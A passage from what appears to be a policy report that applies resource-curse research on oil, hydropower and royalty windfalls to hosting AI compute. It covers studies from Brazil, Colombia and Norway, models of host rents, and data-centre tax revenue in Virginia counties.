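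They then reproduced Haber and Menaldo's regression result exactly and let the effect of oil differ before and after a chosen year. With any break from 1982 to 1990, oil was associated with significantly less democracy in the later period. The size of the effect is less certain. In their preferred model with a 1984 break, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, which is one standard deviation, lowered the democracy score by 4.7 points out of 100 over five years. With a 1980 break, the drop was only 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The change should be somewhat gradual, because governments took control of their oil at different times and often needed five or ten years to do it. Later work that estimated the missing values in these datasets, instead of leaving out countries with gaps, also found a negative relationship only after the nationalisations.

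Andersen and Ross concede that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. Oil prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, so governments would have received much more money even under the old contracts. It's also hard to separate the effect of oil from that of the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, which gave the oil states something to resist. Oil explained only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984.

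Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* considers whether the political curse exists only in certain periods and places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

### Compute before its own 1970s

Most places that host compute today look more like the oil states of the 1950s than those of the 1980s. Outside companies own the chips and sell the output, and the host may collect little more than a property tax. If Andersen and Ross are right, hosting on these terms should do little to make a government less dependent on its voters, because the government keeps too little of the money. But by the same argument, a host could bring on the curse by taxing away most of the profit from its data centres, which would repeat what the oil exporters did in the 1970s. The UAE may skip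 the stage in which outsiders keep most of the profit, since the company leading its largest project is close to the ruling family.

The evidence from before 1980 is less reassuring about regulation. Oil had little effect then on whether countries became democracies, but that doesn't show that the Iraqi government, for example, could make a foreign oil company obey a safety rule. A company that keeps the rent also has more money for lobbying. So the finding counts against theories that depend on a windfall, such as the lost tax bargain, but not against regulatory capture.

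Host governments also gained power over the companies in the 1970s, as Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts. The economic historian Edith Penrose, whom Andersen and Ross quote, wrote in 1976 that governments had cut the size of concessions and imposed stricter rules on drilling and reservoir upkeep. The shift in control that helped autocrats stay in power therefore came with tougher regulation of the industry, at least on paper. A study that measured only democracy would miss this regulation. It may be more relevant to AI safety than the change in democracy, because the question is whether a host can give orders to an operator.

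Democracies may also be at less risk than autocracies. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. On that evidence, hosting compute is unlikely to make Texas or Ireland less democratic, even if it makes them more lenient towards data centres. In the Gulf, compute revenue could replace some of the oil revenue that has helped governments resist pressure for reform.

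### Institutions that came before the resource

Economists have mostly asked a different question, which is why some resource-rich countries grow quickly and others don't. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, extend Torvik's model, in which rents draw entrepreneurs away from productive firms. They add a number for the quality of a country's institutions, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, people who specialise in grabbing rents get all of them. At 1, someone running an honest business gets just as large a share, so grabbing brings no advantage. Everyone produces if institutions are better than this threshold:

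threshold = resource rents ÷ (resource rents + potential profits from production)

The larger a country's resource rents, the better its institutions have to be. Suppose a country could earn $90 billion in profits if all its entrepreneurs produced. Its institutions would need to score at least 0.1 with $10 billion in resource rents, and at least 0.5 with $90 billion. Below the threshold, extra rent makes the whole country poorer. Each entrepreneur who leaves production also leaves the remaining producers with fewer customers, which makes production less profitable and leads more people to leave it.

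To test this, Mehlum and his co-authors used data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. Their measure of institutions was the average of five ratings: the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government would break its contracts. They estimated how growth changes as resource exports become a larger share of national income:

effect on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

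For a country scoring 0.5, the formula gives −6.64, so an increase in resource exports worth 10 percent of national income would reduce growth by about 0.66 percentage points a year. The effect is zero at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. Ireland scored 0.83, so the same increase would have reduced its growth by about 0.16 points. When Mehlum and colleagues left out Africa, the role of institutions was somewhat smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

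If compute follows the same rule, a country that builds honest courts and a competent civil service before the data centres arrive should gain from them, while one that hopes to build these with the proceeds may not. But the rule concerns economic growth, so a country could pass the threshold, grow richer from hosting and still be lenient with the companies behind that growth.

The ratings are also an imperfect guide to safety regulation. Competent officials and honest courts help a regulator, but two of the five ratings measure how safe investors are from the government. A host that promised an operator never to change its rules, and kept that promise, would score well on both. Such a promise, known as a stabilisation clause, could stop the host from introducing a new safety test.

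### Which came first

In all of these results, causation could run the other way, with bad institutions making a country more dependent on oil. Researchers usually measure a country's reliance on resources by dividing its resource exports by its total income. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion worth of oil. One has good courts and $90 billion of other income, so oil makes up 10 percent of its income. The other has corrupt courts that have driven investors away, and only $10 billion of other income, so oil makes up 50 percent. A researcher would find that the country more dependent on oil has worse institutions, even though its corrupt courts caused the dependence.

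*The resource curse revisited and revised* (Brunnschweiler and Bulte, 2008) bases its critique on the distinction between dependence on resources and abundance, measured by the estimated value of resources in the ground. Institutions helped determine how dependent a country was, and once that was accounted for, dependence had no effect on growth. The working-paper version reports that abundance went with faster growth and *better* institutions, and calls the curse a red herring. The published article says only that it "may be" one. *The resource curse hype*, an essay in the online magazine The Broker, argues more bluntly that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and go on exporting commodities, and that there is no paradox to explain.

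Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010) replied in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"* that the measure of abundance was not really independent of the economy. The World Bank had estimated underground wealth by assuming that every country's reserves would last another 20 years, which made the figure for 2000 simply 18.3 times that year's resource rents. A country that was good at extracting oil would therefore appear to have more of it. They also found an error in the income data and several weaknesses in the statistical method. After correcting these problems and using better figures for reserves, they found no clear direct effect of resources on growth. Resources did seem to help stable countries, but they also seemed to make volatile economies more volatile and so slow their growth.

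Meta-analyses reach intermediate conclusions. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 meta-analysis pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy on average, but that the strength of the link varies by region and type of institutions. In 2016, Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and Ayaz Zeynalov pooled 605 estimates of the effect of resources on growth from 43 studies. About 40 percent of the papers found that resources slow growth, 40 percent found no effect and 20 percent found a benefit. Support for an economic curse was weak after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. The case for a political curse is thus stronger than the case for an economic one. Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal strengthened it a little in 2018, when they again found that states relying less on taxes are less democratic. They used a new and more complete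 dataset on government revenue, whereas Haber and Menaldo had revenue figures for only 18 countries.

Cause and effect would be harder to separate for compute than for minerals. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke could argue that whether a country has minerals in the ground is essentially random, but companies choose where to build data centres, and they prefer places that grant permits quickly and impose few conditions. If researchers found that hosts regulate AI more leniently than other countries, the most likely explanation might be that lenient countries attract data centres. Another bias runs in the opposite direction, because rich democracies with competent governments have the capital and power grids that operators need. Andersen and Ross faced the same difficulty with early oil production. In some of their regressions, oil was associated with more democracy before 1980, perhaps only because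 rich democracies invested more in drilling.

A fair test would need places that attracted data centres for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as a large grid connection at an old industrial site. It would also have to compare the same places before and after the data centres arrived.

### Outcomes closer to regulation

A few studies look at institutions directly, and they disagree. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who made the economic curse famous in the 1990s, found at most a weak effect of resources on the quality of institutions, according to Mehlum, Moene and Torvik. Brunnschweiler and Bulte found that abundant resources improve institutions. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argued that if resources do damage institutions, badly governed countries suffer twice, because they waste the income and lose some of the institutions that might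 have stopped the waste.

The former communist countries all had to build new institutions at about the same time, but some got much further than others. Thorsten Beck and Luc Laeven, in *Institution building and growth in transition economies* (2006), identified two major factors behind the differences, dependence on natural resources and the countries' experience under socialism. This is closer to the concern about compute than most of the evidence on democracy, because an AI regulator would also be a new institution. But these countries had inherited their oil and gas industries, whereas a compute host can set up a regulator before the industry develops.

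Other economists have studied transparency, measured by how much data a government reports to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Oil income is associated with less reporting, but income from other minerals is not. The economists acknowledge that this measure is narrow. It covers what a government discloses about its economy, while an AI regulator needs to know what an operator is doing. Still, a government that hides its oil accounts may be unlikely to publish inspection results for a data centre it partly owns.

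None of these samples includes a compute host, and the data in the main studies end by 2006. The studies also treat each country as a single unit. National ratings of the rule of law or bureaucratic quality would barely change if one state legislature dropped an AI bill to please an operator, or if one agency stopped asking for a company's test results. A curse limited to a handful of firms could therefore be serious without showing up in this kind of data.

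Oil and compute also differ in the amounts of money involved. Andersen and Ross's increase of $2,618 per person is in the value of the oil a country produces, whoever receives it. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that would be roughly $890 billion a year. Compute is far smaller than that relative to the national economy. In a county of 150,000 people, the same increase would be about $390 million a year, and a single site can exceed that. The capital cost of the Abilene data centre, spread over Oracle's 15-year lease, is about $2 billion a year. Most of that pays for chips made elsewhere, but even a small share reaching the county could transform its budget.

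## Natural experiments with windfalls inside countries

Two towns in the same country share a constitution, a court system and usually the same political parties. If only one receives a windfall, differences between national institutions can't explain how the towns diverge afterwards. This answers one of the main objections to cross-country studies, but another remains, because a town may have received the money for reasons connected with its government, such as a mayor with friends in the capital. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which geography, a legal formula or a world price determines who gets the money.

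Studies that compare towns would miss any damage that a windfall does at the national level, because a mayor can waste money or take bribes but can't rewrite the constitution or close a national regulator. Such studies still suit data centres fairly well, because much of the property tax on data centres in the United States goes to counties, towns and school districts.

### Oil money that didn't reach residents

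Offshore oil is close to an accidental windfall for towns on Brazil's coast. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays nearly 10 percent of the value of its output in royalties, and municipal governments get about 30 percent of those royalties. Part of a municipality's payment depends on how much of an oilfield lies within its borders when they are extended out to sea. In 2000, royalties made up about 30 percent of revenue in the 25 municipalities with the most oil per person.

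Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had no oil. In 1970, before the offshore discoveries, the two groups looked similar after adjusting for location. A town can earn royalties by hosting pipelines and terminals, and its willingness to host them might depend on its politics. Caselli and Michaels therefore used the oil off each area's coast, rather than the royalties it received, to predict its revenue.

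Revenue rose with oil output, and the municipalities reported spending more on housing, schools, health, transport and payments to households. But surveys and administrative records showed that some services improved a little, some got slightly worse and many didn't change, while household income barely rose. Newcomers hadn't diluted the benefits, because the population of the oil areas grew no faster than elsewhere. Caselli and Michaels called the gap between reported spending and results "missing money" and inferred that officials had embezzled some of it. Their evidence for theft is circumstantial and includes scandals involving the mayors of several of the largest oil-producing municipalities.

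Closer supervision may recover part of the loss. Gallego, Maldonado and Trujillo studied a reform in Colombia that changed how the government shared out royalties and added controls on spending. Several measures of household welfare improved afterwards, but because both changes came at once, the improvement can't be credited to the controls alone.

### Larger budgets and weaker candidates

Brazil's federal government also sends money to municipalities according to their population, and the amount jumps at fixed thresholds. A town just above a threshold gets noticeably more than an otherwise similar town just below it. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012) used these jumps to estimate how extra money affects local politics. Some towns received the wrong amount for their population, so the economists used the official rule to predict transfers and isolate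 the variation it caused. They measured corruption from federal audits of randomly chosen municipalities. The sample was 1,202 municipalities, according to *Constitutional Transfers from the Municipal Participation Fund*, a summary by the Brazilian institute IDP.

| Outcome | Effect of 10% more in transfers | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, broad measure | +4.7 percentage points | +6% |
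| Corruption, severe violations only | +7.3 points | +16% |
| Mayor's challengers with a college degree | −2.7 points | −6% |
| Mayor's chance of re-election | +4 points | +7% |

Corruption was already common. The figures imply that severe violations turned up in nearly half of the cases on average.

Brollo and colleagues use a model to explain why mayors became more corrupt and also more likely to win. In the model, voters know the size of the budget and can see the services they get, but can't see theft. Suppose voters expect $10 million worth of services and the mayor secretly takes $1 million. Services turn out 10 percent worse than expected, and voters conclude that he is incompetent. If they had expected $20 million worth, the same theft would make services only 5 percent worse, so he could steal more at the same risk. The chance to steal then attracts less able candidates. People with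 good careers outside politics have more to lose if auditors catch them, so they gain less from the extra money. The mayor can take still more when he faces weaker challengers.

Two further results support this explanation. Voters punished mayors less for exposed corruption in towns just above the thresholds, and extra money increased corruption more where the challengers were less educated. But Stephan Litschig studied the same transfers in the 1980s and found that they increased spending on schools and improved literacy.

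In this model, the ease of hiding theft depends on the size of the budget. If voters knew the total, theft would be as easy to hide with ordinary taxes as with federal transfers. The estimates are for a 10 percent change in transfers, whereas a large data centre could double a rural county's revenue. The effect might not grow in proportion, and it might not appear at all in a county with regular audits and a local newspaper.

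### Hydropower in a well-governed country

Of the cases in these studies, Norwegian hydropower is the most similar to data centres. Hydropower plants are expensive, fixed installations that need few workers, and nearby towns receive income from them partly as compensation for local environmental damage. This income has helped win local support for new plants, much as the promise of tax revenue does for data centres.

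The money comes mainly from a property tax on the plants, a tax on each kilowatt-hour they produce, and a town's right to buy up to a tenth of the electricity cheaply and resell it. In 2007, the property tax supplied on average 64 percent of hydropower income in the municipalities that had any. Hydropower provided about 10 percent of these municipalities' total revenue, but 67 percent in Sirdal, which has about 1,700 people.

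Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, tested whether richer municipalities used their money less efficiently. They measured efficiency by scoring each municipality on the quantity and quality of six services, including schools, health care and care for the elderly, and dividing the score by its spending on them. Their data covered between 357 and 387 municipalities a year from 2001 to 2007.

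A badly run municipality might raise more revenue to make up for its own waste, which would make revenue look harmful when it wasn't. To avoid this, Borge and colleagues predicted revenue using natural features a council can't control, such as the steepness of its rivers. They measured the length of river in each municipality with a slope above 4 degrees, gave more weight to rivers carrying more water, and multiplied the result by the year's rain and snowfall and the national electricity price. They then divided by the population ten years earlier.

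An extra 1,000 kroner per person (about $165), or about 4 percent of an average municipality's revenue, reduced the efficiency score by 2.6 points, from an average of about 105. If a council spent the money evenly across its services, spending would rise by about 4.3 percent and the services provided by about 1.7 percent. Residents would still be better off, but they would get only about 40 percent of the improvement the money would have bought at the old level of efficiency.

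Some of this loss may reflect diminishing returns rather than waste. A town that already has good nursing homes will get less from the next krone than a town with poor ones, even if nobody misuses it, and an efficiency score can't distinguish this from waste. The statistical evidence is also not overwhelming, since the link between the rivers and actual revenue only just passed the usual test of strength. But the result held when the economists left out extreme scores, or all municipalities with more than 10,000 people.

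The harm looks much more serious in Brazil than in Norway. In Brazil, extra transfers led to more severe corruption and oil money brought residents few visible benefits, while Norwegian towns seem mostly to have become slack. The comparison is loose because nobody measured the same outcome in both countries. Still, it fits the argument of Mehlum, Moene and Torvik that good institutions limit the damage. For a county in Texas or Virginia, the Norwegian result is probably the better guide.

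Norway also tightened its control of the hydropower industry while its towns relied on income from it. In the 25 years before the study appeared, the country added only small new installations, because licensing decisions gave more weight to the landscape and the environment. The national government licenses large plants, so the towns that depended most on the income didn't have the final say. This single case doesn't test cause and effect, but it's encouraging for a host country whose national government regulates AI while its counties collect the tax.

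### A peso of tax and a peso of royalty

Rentier state theory holds that money from outside does more harm than money collected from residents. Borge and colleagues found no sign of this in Norway. An extra 1,000 kroner per person from hydropower was associated with a 3.0-point fall in efficiency, compared with a 3.9-point fall for the same amount from other sources.

This part of the study is much weaker, as the paper acknowledges. The study had no natural experiment for the other revenue, and a simple comparison between municipalities, without following each one over time, gave the opposite result. The "other" category also includes central government grants, which residents don't pay directly. In addition, local councils have little control over most tax rates.

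Colombia offers a better test. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared property tax with oil royalties in 969 municipalities between 2005 and 2011. Royalties rose and fell with the world oil price, which Colombia is too small a producer to affect. Property tax revenue rose by about 25 percent when the national geography institute revalued a town's land and buildings, and the institute mostly decided when to do so. In 2011 and 2012, for example, 80 percent of the towns with a new valuation were on a list it had drawn up at the start of the year.

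An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax, roughly $4 at the 2004 exchange rate, increased school enrolment by 1.4 percent and improved an index of water quality by 14 percent. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect on either, and Martínez puts the difference at a factor of ten or more. Royalties had less effect even though the law required towns to spend at least three quarters of them on education, health, water and sanitation until they met national targets. Towns could spend most of their property tax as they liked.

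Royalties increased misconduct. Another 10,000 pesos in royalties per person raised the chance that the national watchdog would prosecute the mayor by one percentage point, compared with an average of 19 percent over a term. The mayor of one oil-rich town paid for spa treatments for city hall staff. The town of Arauca lost about $5 million in royalties when an informal firm managing the money went bankrupt. Higher property tax revenue seemed to make prosecutions less likely, but the 2016 estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The published version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martinez 2025), reports that higher tax revenue does reduce prosecutions.

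Towns didn't simply save their royalties, although they had reason to be careful. An oil boom may end at any time, while a new valuation raises revenue for years. A prudent mayor wouldn't hire teachers with money that might disappear, so royalties could look useless even if they were only being saved. But when Martínez added up royalties over several years, he found that towns had spent them about as fully as their tax revenue. Services in the oil towns had still not improved after seven years.

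Gadenne (2012), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a programme that helped Brazilian towns modernise their tax offices. Local governments were more accountable when local taxes supplied a larger share of their money.

Borge and colleagues are unconvinced that the source of revenue should matter, because a wasted dollar of resource money costs residents as much as a wasted dollar of tax. The government could have used either one to improve a school or lower a tax bill. Martínez gives two reasons why the source might matter. People may not know about the resource money, since they feel a tax increase at once but would have to follow oil prices and output to know how much their town received in royalties. Or they may be angrier about losing money that was once their own.

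Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested people's reactions directly through experiments on revenue and information with 1,863 Indonesian citizens, as part of a public awareness campaign. People were more motivated to monitor and punish their government when they paid taxes, according to the notice for a talk she gave, the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* Martínez adds that the effect persisted when people had the same information about the money, which suggests that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. FORRT's replication database entry, *Keeping the Public Purse*, reports that other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims. That confirms most of the calculations, but doesn't show that people elsewhere would react the same way.

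If people monitor a government more closely when they pay it taxes, a windfall does further damage when it leads the government to tax them less. Brigitte Castaneda found that after a 2012 reform redistributed royalties in Colombia, towns that lost royalties collected more tax, and towns that gained them collected so much less that their total income didn't change. In Peru, mining money reduced property tax collection between 2009 and 2019, especially where the money was steady, according to *Nueva publicación de los profesores César Contreras y José Carlos Orihuela*, an announcement from the Peruvian university PUCP. Good administration seems to help, since *Avoiding a natural resource curse?*, which covers 1,078 Colombian municipalities, found that oil and mining towns made more effort to collect taxes if their administrations were efficient.

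Both the amount of revenue and its source probably matter. The Norwegian and Brazilian results show that a larger budget can do harm by itself, and the Colombian results suggest that the harm is greater when the money doesn't come from residents. The source may matter less in Norway because national rules and audits partly replace the pressure that angry taxpayers exert elsewhere, but Borge and colleagues couldn't test this because all their municipalities had the same national institutions.

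### Data centre property tax as a tax and as a windfall

Colombia's property tax improved services, probably because thousands of households got higher bills. A property tax on a data centre has the same legal form, but a company pays it, and residents may see their own bills fall. The revenue is therefore closer to a royalty in how well it keeps officials honest. Norway's experience supports this, since most hydropower income there also came from a property tax on equipment that residents didn't own.

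Data centre taxes only partly resemble royalties, because residents of most American counties still pay property tax themselves. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres pay a large share of local taxes, but residents still get tax bills and have reason to complain about them. Tax rates and budgets are also public, so residents can find out what a data centre pays more easily than a Colombian could work out the month's royalties.

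The risk depends largely on whether the county spends the new money or uses it to cut household taxes. Suppose households pay $100 million a year in property tax and a new data centre adds another $100 million. If the county leaves household taxes alone, its budget doubles, but residents pay as much as before and have the same reason to watch the council. If it cuts household taxes in half, the budget is $150 million and residents pay only a third of it. Leaving taxes alone carries more of the risk that Brollo and colleagues found, because there is more money to waste. Cutting them carries more of the risk in Martínez's results, because fewer people feel that the money is theirs. The cut also gives every household a direct reason to keep the operator happy.

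These natural experiments provide a good deal of evidence on how windfalls affect spending and elections, but very little on whether a government goes easy on the company that pays. Economists chose windfalls that depended on rivers, coastlines, population counts and oil prices because the towns couldn't influence them. That also meant nobody could take the money away from a mayor who had been too strict. Unlike a hydropower company, which can't move a waterfall, a data centre operator can threaten to build its next site in another county.

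None of the windfalls in these studies came from a data centre, but the Norwegian method would transfer quite well. A researcher could measure how much spare electricity capacity each county's substations had before the AI boom, then multiply it by national spending on data centres in each later year to predict which counties gained revenue. Old factory towns often have large substations, so the study would have to control for industrial decline. Like the earlier studies, it could then examine the cost of public services and the quality of candidates. The best measure of leniency might be how often local inspectors checked the data centres' backup generators, compared with similar equipment at firms that paid the county much less.

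## What hosts earn: financial models and public accounts

The towns in Brazil, Colombia and Norway received windfalls that were large relative to their budgets. Hosting compute could do similar harm only if enough money reaches the host. Two economic models from 2026 give an idea of how much a host could charge an operator. Public accounts in Virginia record what the state and its counties collect and give away.

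### Why cheap electricity earns little rent

Some energy-rich countries hope to use their cheap electricity to export compute. In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) tested this idea with a trade model of 85 countries.

In Lokshin's model, a country's cost of producing compute depends on its electricity, hardware and buildings. He corrected for energy subsidies, which make production look cheaper than it is. He then added the costs of selling abroad, including the delay in sending data over long distances and a premium for distrust between the buyer's and seller's countries.

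Hardware accounts for about 90 percent of the cost of a unit of compute, and chips cost roughly the same everywhere. Even if a host gave away its electricity, land and buildings, a typical operator would save only about a tenth of its costs. The cost of producing compute differs by 12 to 20 percent between countries. By comparison, an oil producer with costs of $20 a barrel and a price of $70 earns a rent of $50 a barrel, or two and a half times its costs.

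Distrust and expensive finance can easily outweigh such small savings. When Lokshin's model includes distrust, developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to OECD members. A local operator that pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large cloud company from a rich country also spends about $0.29 more for every hour it runs a chip. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil have attracted the most investment among developing countries, although they rank in the middle on cost.

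A host earns little from cheap power and more from its reputation. According to Lokshin, countries lack enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, credible power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the buyers' governments. Compute is therefore less likely than oil to enrich a badly run government, which could seize an oilfield and keep the oil but would lose customers' trust by seizing a data centre. The same need for trust could discourage a well-run government from adding safety rules, if operators see any new rule as a sign of instability. This risk is lower if the host announces the rule before anyone builds.

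### What a site is worth in different countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also used their model to estimate how much a site is worth in a given location, and arrived at roughly $10 billion for an American one. They assumed a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia GB200 chips that rent at first for $10 an hour each, are in use 70 percent of the time and are replaced every four years. They added up twelve years of income after costs and taxes, plus the site's estimated value at the end, and discounted future amounts by 6 percent a year on top of inflation.

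The same site in the UAE was worth about 3.5 percent more, largely because it could open sooner. Losing the tax incentives that American states typically offer would cost the American site $338 million, slightly less than the $353 million it would lose from a six-month delay. A state that could approve projects six months faster could therefore drop its tax breaks and remain just as attractive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to do roughly this rather than spend scarce public money on an already lucrative industry.

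### How much rent a host could take

The UAE's 3.5 percent lead suggests how much more it could charge before an operator would rather build in the United States. The following calculation is this report's own, but it uses figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

The lead is worth 3.5 percent of $10 billion, or $350 million, as a single sum today. To turn this into a yearly charge over twelve years at the same 6 percent rate, divide it by 8.38, which is today's value of receiving $1 a year for twelve years:

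yearly ceiling = $350 million ÷ 8.38 = about $42 million per 100 megawatts

The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is 50 times as large, so it could bring in at most about $2.1 billion a year. That is about 4 percent of the $55 billion or so that an exporter earns each year by selling 3 million barrels of oil a day at a rent of $50 a barrel.

This ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- The operator cares only about profit and could build in the United States at the usual speed.
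- Value grows in proportion to size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this roughly holds up to 1 gigawatt, but 5 gigawatts is far larger.
- The charge comes on top of the taxes that the model already deducts in each country.
- The host collects the whole sum in twelve years. The $10 billion includes income after that, so a permanent charge would have to be lower, at about $21 million per 100 megawatts or roughly $1 billion for the campus.

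War can also lower the ceiling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two versions of the war with Iran. In the short one, construction takes six months longer, building costs rise by 10 percent and insurance costs 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year. The long one doubles the delay, the rise in building costs and the insurance rate. The UAE falls 1.7 percent behind the United States in the short war and 7.8 percent in the long one. A negative figure in the table is what the host would have to give the operator to make up the difference.

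| Situation | Advantage per 100 MW | Per year, 100 MW | Per year, 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE compared with the US, without the war | $350 million | $42 million | $2.1 billion |
| UAE, short war | −$170 million | −$20 million | −$1.0 billion |
| UAE, long war | −$780 million | −$93 million | −$4.7 billion |
| Any site that opens a year before the best alternative | $543 million | $65 million | $3.2 billion |

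The last row may be the most realistic when operators are short of power everywhere, because they are then choosing between a site now and a site later. If American projects became slower, the UAE could charge more, but by less than the full cost of the American delay. A one-year delay would put the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, and operators could go to those countries instead.

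A government that owns the chips could earn far more than one that only hosts them. It would keep the whole $10 billion, which by the same arithmetic is about $1.2 billion a year for 100 megawatts and $60 billion for 5 gigawatts, as much as the large oil exporter earns. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the model assumes that each new generation of chips will be about as profitable as the current one. But it suggests that compute could support a rentier state.

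A state that owns the chips it hosts would earn most of its compute income from owning them, since it could earn nearly as much from the same chips in Texas. The UAE's compute earnings therefore depend mainly on what share of the chips it owns, in Abu Dhabi and elsewhere. Similarly, governments became rich from oil only after they took control of production.

### Loudoun County's budget

American counties earn much less than this in total, but their budgets are small. Loudoun County, in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, D.C., has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Its first opened nearly thirty years ago, so the county's accounts cover ordinary internet and cloud services as well as AI.

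Loudoun County expects nearly $1.3 billion from data centres in the fiscal year ending in June 2027, or 40 percent of its general fund, which pays for everyday services. The figure comes from *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) by The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group that wants the state to tax the industry more. In fiscal 2018, the county collected $195.2 million from its tax on business computer equipment, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*.

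Loudoun County is becoming more dependent on data centres for revenue. They supply 45 percent of its local taxes and 69 percent of this year's growth in those taxes, according to *FY 2027 Budget*, a slide deck from the residents' group Loudoun Coalition. The coalition wants the county to slow its spending growth, use the extra data centre money instead of new borrowing, and rely on homeowners again for most new revenue.

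That would reverse a long decline in the county's property tax rate, which fell from $1.285 per $100 of value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026, according to *Workloads Watts Where They Land*, a presentation by the county's economic development director (Rizer, 2025). The lower rate saves the owner of a $700,000 house $3,360 a year. Rising house prices, as well as data centres, helped the county lower the rate.

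Loudoun has spent more on schools and roads while lowering its residents' tax rate, which exposes it to both of the risks in the Brazilian and Colombian studies. If the data centres left, the county would have to raise household taxes or cut services that residents now expect.

#### Forecasts and ageing servers

Loudoun taxes mostly the equipment inside the buildings, and the taxable value of a server falls by half after one year, according to Bisnow, a property news outlet. At the county's rate of $4.15 per $100, servers with a taxable value of $1 billion bring in $41.5 million in one year and about $20.8 million in the next. The operator would have to install another $500 million worth of servers to keep the county's revenue steady.

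If nobody in Loudoun bought a new server for a year, the county could lose up to half of its $1.3 billion in data center revenue, a loss equal to 20 percent of the general fund. The actual loss would be smaller because some of the equipment is older and some of the revenue comes from buildings and land. Still, few governments could replace even a tenth of their budget in a year.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has often misjudged its revenue from taxing data center equipment. In fiscal 2018, it collected $40 million more from the tax than it had budgeted. It later expected equipment worth $11.2 billion but found only $10.1 billion, leaving a $60 million shortfall, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Loudoun County budget hit by data center $60m tax revenue shortfall*. Staff suspected that chip shortages during the pandemic were the cause. The next forecast was more cautious and proved too low,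 as Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reported.

Long-range forecasts were also too high. NetChoice, a technology industry group, cites a county projection of about $1.37 billion from computer equipment alone by fiscal 2026, with a low estimate of $1.06 billion. The county now expects to receive slightly less than the main projection, and a year later than forecast, despite an AI boom that its staff could hardly have foreseen.

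Marketplace's *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?* (2026) explains that falling server values give Loudoun County a reason to approve more sites. The county's revenue commissioner, Robert Wertz, says a stabilisation fund gives it some time to adjust. Its budget director says the county would then have to raise revenue or cut spending.

One Loudoun County resident, a retired teacher, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more in tax each year if that stopped new data centres. In September 2026, the county board delayed a vote on a proposal that would have halted 23 data centre projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data center projects*).

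### A higher tax in one county and a lower one in another

Neighbouring Prince William County expects $549.7 million from data centres in fiscal 2027, more than ten times what it collected from them in fiscal 2020. Data centres supply about 28 percent of the tax revenue in the county's general fund, according to Potomac Local (2026).

Prince William County raised its tax on computer equipment after the data centre industry arrived. The rate was once a favourable $1.25 per $100 of value, according to the county's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022). It was $2.15 in 2023 and rose to $3.70 in 2024, Prince William County (2025) reports. Operators kept investing, and the county expected equipment to remain its largest source of data centre revenue.

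Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts this tax rise, but the new rate was still below Loudoun's $4.15, so an operator would not have saved on this tax by moving to neighbouring Loudoun. The rise also came during a boom, when few companies wanted to give up a site with power. It shows that a county can impose a costly change on data centres it relies on for revenue, although a county gains money from a higher tax and would gain none from a safety rule.

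Louisa County, in central Virginia, has used its data centre money to cut the tax rate on residents' personal property by 15 percent, from $2.43 per $100 to $2.07. The county had considered a one-year rebate, but its supervisors chose a lower rate that will last until they vote to raise it, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. Residents will then face a tax increase if the data centre money falls, which gives local politicians a stronger reason to protect that money than a one-year rebate would have.

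### What Virginia gives up

The state of Virginia is in a very different position from its counties. It exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on servers, software and cooling equipment, including replacements. To qualify, operators generally have to invest $150 million and create at least 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

News reports give different figures for the cost of Virginia's data center sales tax exemption. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives $1.6 billion for the most recent fiscal year, while others give $1.9 billion. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts it at $1.94 billion for fiscal 2025, including state and local sales tax. The lower figure may cover only the state's share. The official figure comes from the operators,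 and the state didn't check it independently.

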